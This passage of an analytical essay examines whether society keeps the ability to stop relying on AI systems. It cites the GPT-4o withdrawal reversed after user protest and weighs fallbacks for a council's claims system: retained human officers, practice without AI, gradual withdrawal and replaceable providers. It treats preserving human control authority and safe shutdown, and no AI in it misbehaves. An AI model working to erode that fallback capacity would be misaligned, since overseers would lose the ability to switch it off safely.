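Dependence can also be emotional. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

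A newer model replaced GPT-4o at once, so these users still had access to an AI system, but their attachment to GPT-4o was enough to reverse its withdrawal. The episode is weaker evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI had removed GPT-4o as a product decision and might have resisted the protests if it had considered the model dangerous. OpenAI kept its control authority in the end but took six months longer to use it, and a safety proof should include that delay in its margin.

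### What could serve as a terminal set instead

If "off" is not safe by itself, the designer needs another terminal set. Maintaining human capacity comes closest to providing one. The council could permanently employ enough officers to decide 40 claims a week by hand. Stopping the system would then always be safe for urgent claims, provided that the council hires and trains a replacement for every officer who leaves.

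To use this as a terminal set, the council would have to test its officers on real urgent claims, show that it can replace those who leave, and prove that their funding will continue. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. While the system runs, the service looks just as good without these officers, so cutting them is as tempting as cutting the appeals reviewers was.

Regular practice without the system is cheaper, but it has to restore as much capacity as the council loses. Suppose one month a year without the system restores 3 of the 5 points lost each year. Capacity then falls by 2 points a year and reaches 40 in year 30. This delays the problem by 18 years but doesn't solve it, because the set is invariant only if practice restores all 5 points.

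The Polish study gives some reason for caution about having doctors practise without AI to maintain their skills. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so after its introduction the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it. If the fall in detection was a loss of skill, working without AI almost half the time didn't prevent it. Practising without AI can also be worse for the people served that day. In the same months, doctors found adenomas in about 3 fewer patients per 100 when the AI was off.

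How people use a system between practice sessions may also matter. In the second fraction experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the type of help may not have caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse after losing it. The paper suggests that systems should encourage a first attempt, delay their help or give partial hints. A council that relied on such a design would have to show that the design preserves skill in difficult cases over years, which a short experiment with puzzles can't establish.

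Gradual withdrawal is only a route to a terminal set, but it can still help if staff recover their skills as they take work back. Suppose they regain 10 points in each year of the phase-out instead of losing 5. The council could then begin as late as year 16, when capacity is down to 20, and reach 40 two years later. The council would have to hand back no more claims at each stage than staff can manage, and show that they can recover this fast when few experienced officers remain to train the others. The system must also keep running for those two years, which is acceptable if the council is worried about a slow loss of skill, but not if the supplier has collapsed or the system is causing serious harm now.

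With replaceable providers, the council stops one system and moves its claims to another. It would have to prove that an acceptable replacement is always available, that it can take over the records before urgent claimants lose their homes, and that the two systems are unlikely to fail together. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at once 0.01% of the time. If half of each system's failures come from a shared data centre, that rises to about 0.5%. Two systems built on the same model could also make the same errors, and then switching would not stop the harm.

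Being able to replace the provider protects the service, but it doesn't maintain the staff's own skills. It also doesn't prevent harm that comes from using any such system. If residents moved from one news assistant to another, the newspaper would still lose its subscribers.
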